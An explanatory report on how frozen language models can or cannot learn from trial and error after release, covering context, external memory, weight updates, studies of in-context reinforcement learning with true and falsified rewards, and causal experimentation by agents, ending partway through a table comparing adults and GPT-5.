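# Whether AI models can learn from trial and error after release, and what tools and scaffolding let them find out

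## What can change in an AI system after it is released?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its developer trains it using software that runs the model on very large amounts of text, compares its predictions with the actual text, and adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, so that later predictions are slightly better. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the model keeps no copies of the training text. Training leaves only the adjusted weights, which the model uses to answer every request.

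A model is normally frozen once it is released, meaning that its weights do not change while people use it. A frozen model can still work by trial and error. With suitable software around it, it can run a piece of code, read the error message and write a better version a few seconds later. What remains of that experience depends on whether it ends up in the text of the conversation, in notes outside the model, or in the weights. A lesson in the conversation helps one user until the conversation ends, while a lesson that gets into the weights can reach everyone who uses that model.

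### How context becomes output

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The tokens that the model can take into account when it produces the next one are its context, and the context window is the limit on their number. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts a typical window at around 100,000 tokens and writes the step from context to output roughly as follows:

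next token ~ softmax( (W · f_θ(context) + b) / τ )

Here θ stands for the weights and f_θ for the network, which condenses the whole context into a list of thousands of numbers. W and b, which training also sets, turn that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The user sets the temperature τ, and a low value concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the calculation again.

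When a system takes actions, it is convenient to treat many tokens as one action, such as an answer, a command or a database query. The model is then a policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training that makes actions followed by high reward more likely). A policy is written π_θ(action | context), the probability that a model with weights θ takes a given action in a given context. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* that, for a fixed architecture, experience can influence later behaviour only by changing the context or changing θ. A mistake the model made an hour ago affects its present output only if a record of it is in the context or somebody has trained the model on it. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that build up their own library of procedures, concludes that if θ is frozen, all adaptation has to come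 through the input.

Because sampling is random, the same weights and context can produce a wrong answer now and a right one a minute later. An improved second answer is therefore weak evidence that the system learned anything from the first.

### Tools, scaffolds and memory

A tool is anything the model can call to act or to obtain information, such as a web search or a program that executes code. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool as a name, a description, an optional list of parameters and an executable function. The name, description and parameters are in the model's context, while the function runs elsewhere. To use the tool, the model generates structured text containing the tool's name and the values to pass to it. Other software recognises this text, runs the function and appends the result to the context, and the model continues generating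 from there. The model's weights don't change, but its context now contains information that may not have appeared in any training text, such as today's stock level in a particular warehouse.

That other software is the scaffold, which many sources call a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the arrangement as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The scaffold assembles the context, interprets the model's output, calls the tools, tracks the state of the task and starts the next round. A model in such a scaffold is an agent. In each round, the model proposes an action, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the context. This loop runs until the agent finishes or reaches a limit.

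When the session ends, its context normally goes with it. To keep something for later, the scaffold has to write it down in an external memory, which may be a text file, a database or a folder of procedures, and put it back into the context of a later session. *Memento-Skills* expresses this as

π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

where s is the current situation, M the memory, c one stored item, μ the probability that the retrieval software picks that item, and p the frozen model's probability of taking action a. The behaviour on the left changes whenever M changes, although p never does. In the system that the paper describes, a failed task sets off a search for the procedure most responsible for the failure. A language model then rewrites that procedure, and the system returns to the old version if the new one fails an automatic test.

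External memory affects the policy by supplying context, but it deserves separate treatment because stored text outlives the conversation and several agents can share it. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which aims to measure learning over long periods, defines continual learning in agents as using past attempts and feedback to update the persistent state of the harness, the model's parameters, or both. Under this definition, a correction that disappears with the conversation would not count as continual learning.

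Changing a model's weights takes further training, but the change doesn't have to affect every user. Mirtaheri and colleagues train an adapter, a comparatively small set of additional weights, and leave the base model unchanged for its other users.

| | Conversation | External memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a change lasts | Until the conversation ends or the text drops out of the context | Until somebody edits or deletes the entry, though it has an effect only when the scaffold retrieves it | As long as that version of the model or adapter stays in use |
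| Who shares it | The participants in that conversation | Everyone whose agents use the same store | Everyone who uses those weights, which may be one customer or all of them |
| What it costs | No training, but extra text to process and less room in the window | The same for each retrieved entry, plus storage, retrieval and upkeep | A training run, but no room in the context afterwards |
| How to undo it | Remove the text or start a new conversation | Correct or delete the entry | Restore earlier weights, remove the adapter or train again |

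A model can use text in its context for its very next action, but experiences stored there compete for limited space, and the model has to process them again with each use. Lessons stored in the weights take up no context space, but, as Mirtaheri and colleagues note, an update that helps with one task can harm performance on another. Weight updates are also harder to undo cleanly than the table suggests. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of memory and harness design, observes that knowledge in the weights is spread over billions of parameters, which makes it hard to inspect or update selectively. An engineer can delete one false sentence from a file, but restoring last month's weights to remove a false lesson also removes everything else the model has learned since.

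### A working definition of trial and error

In the rest of this report, a system learns by trial and error if it acts, receives feedback, and then does better than it would have without that experience. Feedback is any information about how an attempt went, such as an error message or a score. The stateless baseline, used for comparison, is the same system starting each task with no record of earlier ones. This definition applies wherever the lesson is stored, although some writers use "learning" only for changes to the weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* does.

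Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, give the comparison a precise form. A stateless system responds to the current problem alone, π(x_t). A stateful one also has the history of earlier problems and rewards, π(x_t, H_{t−1}). The gain on problem t is the reward with history minus the reward that the same system gets on the same problem without it:

g_t = r_t(stateful) − r_t(stateless)

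One of their tasks shows why the subtraction matters. An agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, where column names are cryptic and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of them it leaves unused. Suppose it needs three queries for the tenth question, which gives a reward of 0.8. If the same agent needs twelve queries for that question when starting fresh, the baseline is 0.2 and the gain is 0.6. If it needs only four when starting fresh, the gain is about 0.07, and the good score mostly reflects an easy question or a capable model. To compare different tasks, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the difference between the best attainable score and the baseline, which gives the share of the possible improvement that the system achieved.

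Results vary with the random draw, so a single baseline run is not enough. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) averages five runs without memory and compares every method against that mean. Mirtaheri and colleagues have the agent make 16 parallel attempts at each new task. They score these attempts before anything from the task enters the context or the weights, so the score reflects what the agent learned from earlier tasks.

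A model can succeed on a retry without having learned anything from its first attempt. If it solves a problem 30% of the time, it will solve it at least once in two independent attempts 51% of the time. A test of whether the model learned should therefore compare its second attempt with another attempt made without any record of the first.

Feedback also varies in how much of the answer it reveals. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested an agent with frozen weights and an external memory, giving it verdicts on its results and corrections after the fact. Using Mistral Large, the agent succeeded on a single trial 2.6 times as often as a version that could only look things up in a fixed collection of documents. Both kinds of feedback meet the definition, but a correction leaves the agent less to find out for itself than a bare "failed" does.

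### One rejected call, followed through each route

Suppose an agent at a logistics firm has to book a delivery through the firm's private programming interface (API), the set of commands one program uses to make requests of another. The documentation mentions a date field but gives no format. The agent sends 03/12/2026, and the interface returns "invalid date". The model's weights could not have contained the right format, because no training text described the interface. Hallinan and colleagues use the term "documentation opacity" for cases like this, where a tool behaves predictably and could be described, but the description is missing or wrong. They reproduce the situation in tests by disguising function names and deleting the descriptions, so an agent has to call each function to work out what it does.

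For the next call, the rejected date and the error message are both in the context, so the agent is less likely to repeat the same format and more likely to try a different one. It tries 2026-12-03, which the interface accepts. The agent already had general knowledge of this format from its weights, but it learned from the trial that this interface uses it. An agent can also look for such facts before it needs them. *ZhuLong* (2026), a system that writes scripts for chip-design software, checks the documentation for gaps, such as missing limits on a parameter, and runs test scripts to fill them.

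The agent can keep using the accepted format for the rest of the session, unless the scaffold drops or shortens the older text to make room. A new session starts with the original context. If nobody saved a note about the format, the agent has the same weights and instructions as it did at the start, so it is just as likely to send the wrong format again.

A note changes that, and *I-PTC* (2026), a paper on agents that call tools by writing code in small steps, describes one way to automate the note-taking. After each batch of tasks, software collects the errors that the interfaces returned and the code that caused them. A language model then adds one or two sentences to the description of each affected command, and agents in later sessions get the longer description from the start. In the invented case, the addition might be "dates must have the form YYYY-MM-DD", and the next agent's first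 call would succeed. However, a note is reliable only while the thing it describes stays the same. For this reason, Asawa and colleagues change the layout of their database halfway through the task, which makes earlier lessons about its tables false. If the logistics firm changed its date format, the note would keep causing errors until a person or the agent corrected it.

Which other users benefit from a lesson depends on where it is stored. A colleague whose agent uses the same descriptions gets it at once, but someone at another company using the same model from the same provider does not, because the two users share only the model's weights, which have not changed. To pass the lesson on through the weights, the provider would have to obtain the record of the session, include it in the training data for a later model and release that model. Even then, one session among a vast number might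 have no reliable effect. The first user's company could instead pay to train a private copy of the model further, which would pass the lesson only to its own staff.

### What providers do in late 2026

Providers train their models centrally and release the results as new versions. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that each identifier refers to one fixed snapshot, that Anthropic does not update the weights behind it, and that an improved model gets a new identifier. In an older remark, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced in 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic said that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same unchanging file, whichever user they are serving. Microsoft, which hosts models from OpenAI and others for business customers, states that "the models are stateless" and store no prompts or answers. Where a Microsoft service does remember earlier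 messages, it keeps them in a separate data store and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. A customer who pays for further training gets a version that no other customer can use, and the customer can delete it.

A conversation with ChatGPT may contribute to the weights of a later model, but it does not change the shared weights as it happens. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", unless users opt out. On the same page, OpenAI says it retains the data and takes steps to reduce the personal information in it before using it in training. By default, it leaves out data from business customers.

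OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* directs users to one settings page for memory and another for the use of their data in model improvement. If a user switches off training on new conversations, ChatGPT can still recall their preferences, because memory works through stored text.

A model's behaviour can change even when its weights do not. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's apps begin every conversation with a standing set of instructions, which the company revises from time to time. Each revision changes the context for all users of the apps at once. Anthropic also warns that changes to the surrounding infrastructure, such as safety classifiers or the software that selects tokens, occasionally cause small differences in output. A user who notices that a model has "got better" since last week may be seeing the effect of either kind of change, neither of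 which requires the model to have learned anything from use.

This all relies on the companies' descriptions of their own services, which outsiders cannot confirm because they cannot inspect a closed model's weights. The descriptions agree with one another and fit the economics of serving one file to a very large number of people. They describe a commercial practice rather than a technical limit, because in experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues, the adapters change after every round of attempts, while the agent is still working on its tasks.

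## Does a model learn from its own mistakes within a conversation?

Within a conversation, a model whose weights are frozen can learn from a mistake only through the record of it in its context. Models often do better when they can see their earlier attempts, but it is less clear that this is because they can tell which attempts failed. When researchers falsified the scores of those attempts, smaller models performed almost as well as before.

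### How a frozen model learns from text

OpenAI researchers drew wide attention to in-context learning in 2020 with GPT-3, which could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its prompt. If a prompt contains "sea → mar" and "bread → pan", followed by "milk →", a capable model will probably continue with "leche", the Spanish word, although the prompt never mentions Spanish. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the mechanisms behind this as "not fully understood". The three main explanations may be compatible, since they partly describe the same process at different levels.

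According to the Bayesian account, a model has learned many kinds of task in training, and the examples help it infer which one is at hand:

p(answer | examples, question) = Σ_task p(answer | question, task) · p(task | examples, question)

The pair "sea → mar" fits translation into both Spanish and Portuguese, so after one example the probability is split between the two tasks. "Bread → pan" fits only Spanish, which then gets most of the probability. If the model is selecting a task it already knows, that would explain why it needs so few examples. Min and colleagues (2022) found further support for this when they showed that in-context learning still works when the answers in the examples are random. If the examples serve mainly to identify the task, their format and subject can do that even when the answers are wrong. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026)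 takes up the random-answer result.

A more mechanical explanation involves attention heads, parts of the network that weight earlier tokens and pass on information from those with the highest weights. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. If the context contains "order 7731 goes to Leeds", the head makes "Leeds" more likely after a second "order 7731 goes to". *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence. Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads appear during training just as in-context learning improves sharply. In 2025, Crosbie and Shutova disabled the most important induction heads and found that models became much worse at learning from examples. This intervention is stronger evidence that the heads contribute to in-context learning than the timing alone.

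Copying alone can't produce "leche", which appears nowhere in the prompt. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes work on other heads that carry a compact representation of the task, known as a function vector. Yin and Steinhardt found that larger models rely mainly on these heads when they learn from a few examples, and that induction heads may be an earlier stage in their development during training. A function vector could be how the network stores the task it has inferred.

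The last account holds that a model carries out a learning algorithm in its activations, the temporary numbers that it calculates while processing a prompt. Suppose the context contains pairs of numbers (x_i, y_i), and the task is to predict y for a new x with a rule of the form y = w·x. Gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, changes w in small steps that reduce the error. Starting from w = 0, one step on the squared error gives w = η Σ y_i x_i, where η is the step size. The prediction is then

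ŷ = η · Σ_i y_i (x_i · x)

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.2 and a new x of 3, this gives 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6, the correct answer. A simplified attention layer can calculate this sum because it adds up the earlier answers, weighting each by how closely its input matches the new one. The rule w exists only in the activations, and the model's weights do not change.

*When Context Sticks* describes how researchers constructed an attention layer that performs such a step and proved that larger networks can approximate several steps. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes work comparing networks with classical statistical methods on problems such as linear regression. The constructions and proofs show what a network could do, but they are much weaker evidence about what a language model does with a failed program and an error message.

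### From examples to attempts and rewards

In the examples so far, somebody has supplied correct answers. In in-context reinforcement learning, the context contains the model's own attempts, each with a reward. Kwon and colleagues write the context before attempt t as

C_t = ((τ_1, r_1), …, (τ_{t−1}, r_{t−1}))

where τ_i is an earlier attempt and r_i its reward. The model draws its next attempt from π_θ(· | q, C_t), where q is the task description. If this process resembles ordinary reinforcement learning, attempts with high rewards should become more likely and attempts with low rewards less likely.

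*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) showed that a network could acquire this ability through special training. The researchers ran conventional reinforcement learning algorithms on many tasks and recorded their full progress. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict each action from everything that came before it. Because the actions improve over each record, the network had to produce slightly better behaviour than it saw in its context to predict them well. With its weights fixed, it improved through trial and error in several environments, and it needed less data than the algorithm that had produced the records.

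General-purpose language models have had no such training, but *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) argues that they can do much the same. In one test, GPT-4.1 had to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. After each try, the same model scored each step on a scale from 0 to 3, and the software added the attempt and its scores to the context. The prompts asked alternately for something new and for the best answer in light of the earlier scores. After 50 rounds, the model had found a correct solution to 90% of the 100 puzzles, compared with 49% when its attempts were independent.

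The improvement could have come from seeing the earlier attempts, the rewards or the instructions. Song and colleagues found that performance dropped when they set every reward to zero. But a row of zeros marks every attempt as a failure, so it isn't neutral. They also examined 2,048 attention heads in another model, Qwen3-32B. In 29% of them, attention to an earlier response was correlated with that response's reward, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The network evidently distinguishes between high and low rewards, but the correlation doesn't show how much this affects its next answer.

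### What happens when the scores are false

Kwon and colleagues tested this by leaving the attempts in the context and falsifying the rewards. They used two collections of Python programming tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, in which the reward is the share of tests a program passes. They also used ScienceWorld, a text-based game in which an agent carries out school science experiments. In the true condition, each attempt appeared with its real reward. The flipped condition reversed the scale, so a program that passed 90% of its tests appeared with a score of 10%. In the random condition, the scores came from the same range but were unrelated to the attempts, and in the missing condition there were no scores. The researchers compared all four conditions with the stateless baseline.

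The researchers first let Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, accumulate attempts over 50 rounds of programming or 10 rounds of ScienceWorld. With true rewards, it clearly beat the baseline on all three benchmarks. Flipped rewards slightly lowered its scores on the programming tasks, but the scores stayed closer to those with true rewards than to the baseline. The model did about as well with random or missing rewards as with true ones, and none of those differences was statistically significant. But each benchmark had only 40 tasks, so the estimates are imprecise. On HumanEval+, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.037 higher with true rewards than with missing ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.056 to 0.130, so true rewards could still have a useful benefit.

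In these runs, different rewards could lead to different attempts, which then became part of the context. To isolate the effect of the rewards, Kwon and colleagues gave each model five fixed attempts per task and changed only the rewards. They tested six models on 30 tasks from each programming benchmark, for a total of 360 task-model pairs. They called a pair reward-sensitive if the model beat the baseline and did better with true rewards than with either flipped or random ones.

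| Model | No improvement | Improved regardless of reward | Reward-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B-Instruct | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41 | 17 | 2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23 | 35 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21 | 37 | 2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 28 | 28 | 4 |
| All | 213 | 133 | 14 |

Only 14 pairs were reward-sensitive, while 133 improved regardless of the reward and 213 did not improve. Even if a model ignored rewards completely, its score with true rewards would be the highest of the three by luck in roughly a third of the 147 improved pairs. The much lower count of 14 suggests many ties, which are classified as improving regardless of the reward. If a model scores 100% in every condition, the result doesn't show whether true rewards would help on a harder task. The 213 pairs that did not improve likewise include any task that a model already solved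 every time. The table is good evidence that earlier attempts can help without accurate scores, but weaker evidence that accurate scores never matter.

Kwon and colleagues then measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B reproduced an attempt from its context. They put ten attempts into the context, had the model write 500 new programs, and counted those with the same structure as one of the ten, ignoring superficial differences. Without seeing the attempts, the model produced a match 16.3% of the time because it tends to write similar programs. The rate rose to 34.3% when it saw the attempts without rewards, and to 30.5% when it saw them with their true rewards. Even when every attempt had a score of zero, the rate only fell to about 27%, and telling the model to try something different left it at about 30%.

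True rewards raised the rate at which the model reproduced the best attempt from 1.8% to 3.0% and lowered the rate for the worst from 3.1% to 2.5%. But the model had produced that worst program only 0.7% of the time before seeing it, so showing it a failure with an accurate low score still made the failure more likely. An attempt's position in the context mattered more than its reward. The model reproduced the best attempt 13.2% of the time when it came last.

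Kwon and colleagues estimate that showing a model the reward for an earlier attempt changes its probability of repeating that attempt by at most about 14% as much as showing the attempt at all. This figure compares attempts shown with rewards to attempts shown without them. Using their numbers to compare a true reward with a flipped one for the worst attempt gives about 27%, so the reward still has a smaller effect than the attempt itself.

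The attempts did not have to be coherent either. On MBPP+, the model scored about 0.25 on average with memories of real attempts, and about the same when the researchers shuffled the lines of the programs or inserted errors that stopped them from running. Its score fell to 0.12 with attempts at a different task. In ScienceWorld, however, attempts at other tasks were about as useful as the model's own history, so the need for relevant attempts is clear only for programming. Kwon and colleagues conclude that this kind of in-context reinforcement learning is a form of ordinary in-context learning, in which the attempts act as examples and the rewards matter as little as the random answers did in the 2022 experiment.

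### Training a model to use its attempts

These experiments left out models trained specifically for in-context reinforcement learning. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides such training with a method called ORBIT. The model plays the same instance of a game three times in a row, with all earlier play in its context. Its reward in training is the number of successes across the three games. For each instance, the software generates four such series and changes the model's weights to make the series with more successes more likely. Training can therefore favor a series in which the model loses the first game while finding out how the opponent behaves, if that leads to wins in the next two.

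One way to measure this is regret, the difference between the best achievable total and the actual one:

Reg_T = T · J* − E[ Σ_e G^(e) ]

T is the number of games, J* the best expected result per game and G^(e) the result of game e. Suppose a perfect player always wins. An agent whose chances of winning three successive games are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 has a regret of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. An agent with a 0.4 chance of winning each game has a regret of 1.8, even though it does better in the first game.

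Lin and colleagues used ORBIT to train an 8-billion-parameter model on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. They then fixed its weights and tested it on two new games, finding the way through a maze and working out a hidden sequence in Mastermind. By the third try, it succeeded in 55% of mazes and 59% of Mastermind games, compared with 22% and 27% for the original model. Conventional reinforcement learning, which rewarded each game separately, gave 45% and 21% after training on the same games. Practice at the training games alone therefore explains much of the gain in mazes but none of the gain in Mastermind.

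After failing its first maze, the ORBIT model visited 4.7 new locations on average in the next attempt, compared with 1.6 for the original model. A 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2, which is far more capable in general. However, when Lin and colleagues compared model sizes, they reported whichever saved version did best on the third try, which makes the results look better. The experiments also stopped at three attempts because longer histories would not fit into the context of about 32,000 tokens.

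ORBIT shows that a frozen model can learn from its failures if its earlier training rewarded it for doing so. It doesn't show that the model learns from numerical rewards in the way Kwon and colleagues tested, because the tasks give the model information it can use even without a score. In Mastermind, the model gets clues about the hidden sequence after each guess, and in a maze it sees where the walls are.

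### Feedback with more information in it

A programming score of 0.6 means that 40% of the tests failed, but it does not identify them. An error message can give the line that failed, the input that caused the failure and the output that the test expected. The form of the feedback can matter too. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success", Qwen-3.5-9B did noticeably worse with flipped rewards than with true ones, which had not happened with numbers. The words may be easier for the model to use.

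*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared how different kinds of feedback affected eight more capable models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each model attempted the same problem up to 20 times and received either no feedback, its own critique, test results or a verdict on whether the answer was correct. Every condition included all the model's earlier attempts, so the comparison isolates what the feedback adds. The scores are higher than a user should expect because they come from the most accurate of the 20 rounds, which a user could not identify in advance.

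On LiveBench's programming tasks, models averaged 60.2% without feedback, 71.7% when they learned only whether their program had passed the visible tests, and 75.8% with fuller test results. The differences on LiveCodeBench were much smaller, with averages of 72.6%, 72.9% and 74.5%. Details of a failure helped on both benchmarks, but on LiveBench most of the gain came from learning whether the program had passed. Part of that gain may arise because a model that knows its program has passed can keep it, while a model without feedback might replace a correct program with a wrong one.

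How much a bare verdict helps also depends on the number of possible answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with four options each, a verdict after every attempt raised accuracy from 80.0% to 99.5%. A model can achieve this by trying options until one is correct, without understanding the science any better. This meets the definition of learning by trial and error, but the lesson applies only to that question. When a program fails, by contrast, the verdict rules out only one of an enormous number of possible programs. Tu and colleagues treat the results with correctness verdicts as an upper bound, because in ordinary use nobody has the answer key.

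The researchers also tested two models by giving every answer the same verdict, whether or not it was right. On 30 competition mathematics problems, GPT-5 mini scored 93.3% with its own critiques, 91.7% when every verdict was "incorrect" and 90.0% when every verdict was "correct". Under the same conditions, o4-mini, another OpenAI model, scored 91.1%, 83.3% and 73.3%. GPT-5 mini seems to have relied mostly on its own reasoning, while o4-mini evidently took the verdicts into account, which lowered its scores.

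In a separate analysis, Tu and colleagues had GPT-5 classify 6,630 cases in which a wrong answer became right. GPT-5 attributed 47.7% of them to the feedback, and its labels agreed fairly well with human reviewers' labels on a sample of 100. These labels are judgements about transcripts, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison in which only the feedback changes.

More rounds bring diminishing returns. In the same experiments, accuracy on the competition problems rose by 16.7 points in the first 20 rounds and by only 2.2 in the next 30. A long history can even lower accuracy. In *TR-ICRL*, Jiang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had small models answer similar questions first, treated the majority answer as correct, and added written feedback. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 7.9% to 18.8% on a set of competition problems, although part of this gain may come from a majority vote over its final answers.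 Accuracy declined in later steps as the context filled up, and at two points Qwen3-8B fell below its starting accuracy on another set of problems.

### How far the findings extend to larger models

Kwon and colleagues tested open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and mid-range commercial models, but no very large models, which they define as those with more than 100 billion parameters. They measured copying only in Qwen-3.5-9B. Of the models they tested, the more capable ones benefited more often from seeing earlier attempts but were hardly more sensitive to the rewards. GPT-5-mini improved on 39 of its 60 tasks, but only two of those improvements depended on true rewards.

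This indifference may not extend to the largest models. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* cites earlier work in which larger models reacted to noise in the context in qualitatively different ways from smaller ones. The gains from bare test verdicts on LiveBench also suggest that strong models can use a simple signal. But Tu and colleagues did not flip their verdicts case by case, so their results do not show how such models would respond to the false rewards in the other experiment.

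The evidence that informative feedback helps is stronger for capable models. Tu and colleagues found that models with higher initial scores also tended to gain a larger share of the improvement still available to them. The correlation averaged 0.50 across benchmarks, ranging from 0.24 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems to 0.97 on LiveBench, but these figures are rough because the study covered only eight models. Ability did not make up for missing facts, however. On BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions require information from outside the model, most models did worse with their own critiques than with no feedback.

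## What can a system that runs experiments find out that a static model cannot?

A static model, which answers from its weights and prompt alone, may be unable to answer a question because it lacks a fact or because its evidence fits several explanations equally well. A system with tools can often look up a missing fact, but to choose between those explanations it usually has to run an experiment, which means changing something and recording what happens.

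Running an experiment can help a system tell apart two causes that fit the same data. Suppose a company's website became slow on Monday, and that morning an engineer had installed new caching software and an advertising campaign had doubled the number of visitors. A static model cannot know the server's current memory use or what the company's private code does, but somebody could paste both into the prompt. The logs, however, fit either cause, and another month of logs would too if the software stayed on and the visitors kept coming. An agent with permission to switch the software off for ten minutes can find out whether the site speeds up.

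A static model can still guess from what it knows about other websites, but its guesses depend on what its training text covered. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' performance dropped sharply on causal questions that arose after their training data ended. This suggests that the models had recalled some of their answers to older questions rather than working them out.

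### Observation and intervention

Causal inference, the study of how to establish causes from data, distinguishes between observing a variable's value and setting it. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who notices a correlation between a drug, recovery and age. The drug may cause recovery, or age may affect both who takes the drug and who recovers.

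Some invented numbers show how misleading the correlation can be. Of 100 younger patients, 80 take the drug, and of 100 older patients, 20 do. Whether or not they take it, 90% of the younger patients and 30% of the older ones recover. The drug is useless, yet 78% of the people who take it recover, compared with 42% of the others. If a doctor instead assigned the drug at random, both groups would have the same mix of ages and 60% of each would recover. In the notation of causal inference:

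P(recovery | drug) = 0.78

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.60

The "do" marks an intervention. It means somebody set the variable from outside, so its usual causes, here the patient's age, no longer affect it.

A statistician can sometimes calculate the second number without an experiment. If the records include each patient's age, and nothing else influences both drug use and recovery, averaging over the two age groups gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. If nobody recorded the ages, even a million more patients would make the misleading 78% more precise without correcting it.

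*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) explains which causal structures observation can tell apart when there are no hidden common causes. Suppose three variables form either a chain, X → Y → Z, or a fork, X ← Y → Z. In both structures, X and Z are correlated overall but not among cases with the same value of Y, so observation can't separate the two without further assumptions. An experiment that sets X can, because Z then changes in the chain but not in the fork. If the arrows instead run X → Y ← Z, X and Z are correlated only among cases with the same value of Y, and observation can detect that difference. A static model with a good enough table of data could therefore identify this third structure, but it could only guess between the chain and the fork.

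### Four objects and a machine

Psychologists study causal learning with a machine that switches on when certain objects are placed on it. Suppose there are four objects, A, B, C and D, and some of them are active. Under an "any" rule, the machine switches on if at least one active object is on it. Under an "all" rule, it switches on only if every active object is on it. There are 15 non-empty sets of objects that could be active and two possible rules, which makes 30 hypotheses. In this example, the correct hypothesis is that A and B are the active objects and the rule is "all".

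A test rules out every hypothesis that predicted the wrong result. If there are N equally likely hypotheses before a test and M remain after it, the test provided log₂(N/M) bits of information, so a test that halves the number of hypotheses provides one bit.

| Test | Result | Hypotheses left | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 30 | |
| A and B together | On | 15 | 1.00 bit |
| A alone | Off | 6 | 1.32 bits |
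| B alone | Off | 1 | 2.58 bits |

After the first test, 12 "any" hypotheses survive, one for each set that contains A or B. Three "all" hypotheses also survive: A, B, and both together. When A alone fails to start the machine, the remaining hypotheses are the four "any" sets that contain B but not A, "all of B", and "all of A and B". All of these except the true one, "all of A and B", predict that B will start the machine by itself, so the last test, of B alone, identifies the true hypothesis.

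Suppose that a static model receives a record of trials in which somebody else always put A and B on the machine together. The first entry reduces the hypotheses to 15. All 15 predict the result of every later entry, so those entries provide zero bits and rule out none of them. A learner that considered the 15 equally likely would also wrongly favor an "any" rule, by twelve to three.

Three tests were enough in the table partly because of luck. Before the test of B alone, five of the six hypotheses predicted that the machine would switch on, so the test would provide only 0.65 bits on average. Testing C and D together would have split the six hypotheses evenly and provided one bit, the most that a test with two possible results can provide on average. An agent that always chose the test with the highest expected information would therefore have needed four tests here, but over many different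 machines, choosing this way tends to reduce the number of tests needed.

Experiments have limits too. No test can separate "any of A" from "all of A", because they describe the same behaviour. Because of such pairs, the 30 hypotheses describe only 26 distinguishable machines. An experimenter also has to be able to make the change a test requires. If A and B had been glued together, six hypotheses would remain after every possible test.

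The machine is also more reliable than most experiments. *CausalGame*, a benchmark in which agents design experiments, includes noisy measurements, hidden common causes and biased selection of data because real research faces them. If the machine gave the wrong result 10% of the time, a single failure of B alone would raise the probability of the true hypothesis from one in six to 64%, rather than to certainty. Repeating that test would raise it further, but repeating the test of A and B together would still not separate the hypotheses that predict the same result for it.

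### How people and models did with such a machine

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave 306 adults a computer version of this task. The 102 active participants chose their own tests and decided when to stop. The 102 passive observers each watched the tests and results of one active participant. The 102 passive proposers suggested their own tests but received the results of an active participant's tests instead. The machine followed an "any" rule for half of each group and an "all" rule for the other half.

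Under the "all" rule, 69% of the active participants identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of the observers and 12% of the proposers. The rule itself was identified by 82%, 69% and 57%, respectively. Each group had 51 people, so the 24-point difference between active participants and observers in identifying the objects has a margin of error of roughly 19 points, and its size is uncertain.

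The observers had seen the same tests and results as the active participants, so a perfect reasoner would have done equally well in either group. The difference therefore comes from how people use evidence. Those who choose a test probably have a hypothesis in mind that the result will confirm or refute, while an observer may be wondering about something else. The proposers' very low score fits this explanation, but it may also reflect confusion, since someone who proposes testing A alone and then receives the result for a different combination could easily draw a false conclusion.

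Samiei and colleagues also tested six language models, with 24 trials for each rule. A trial counted as correct only if the participant or model identified both the objects and the rule.

| | Correct under "all" | Correct under "any" | Average tests in correct "all" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 10.4 |
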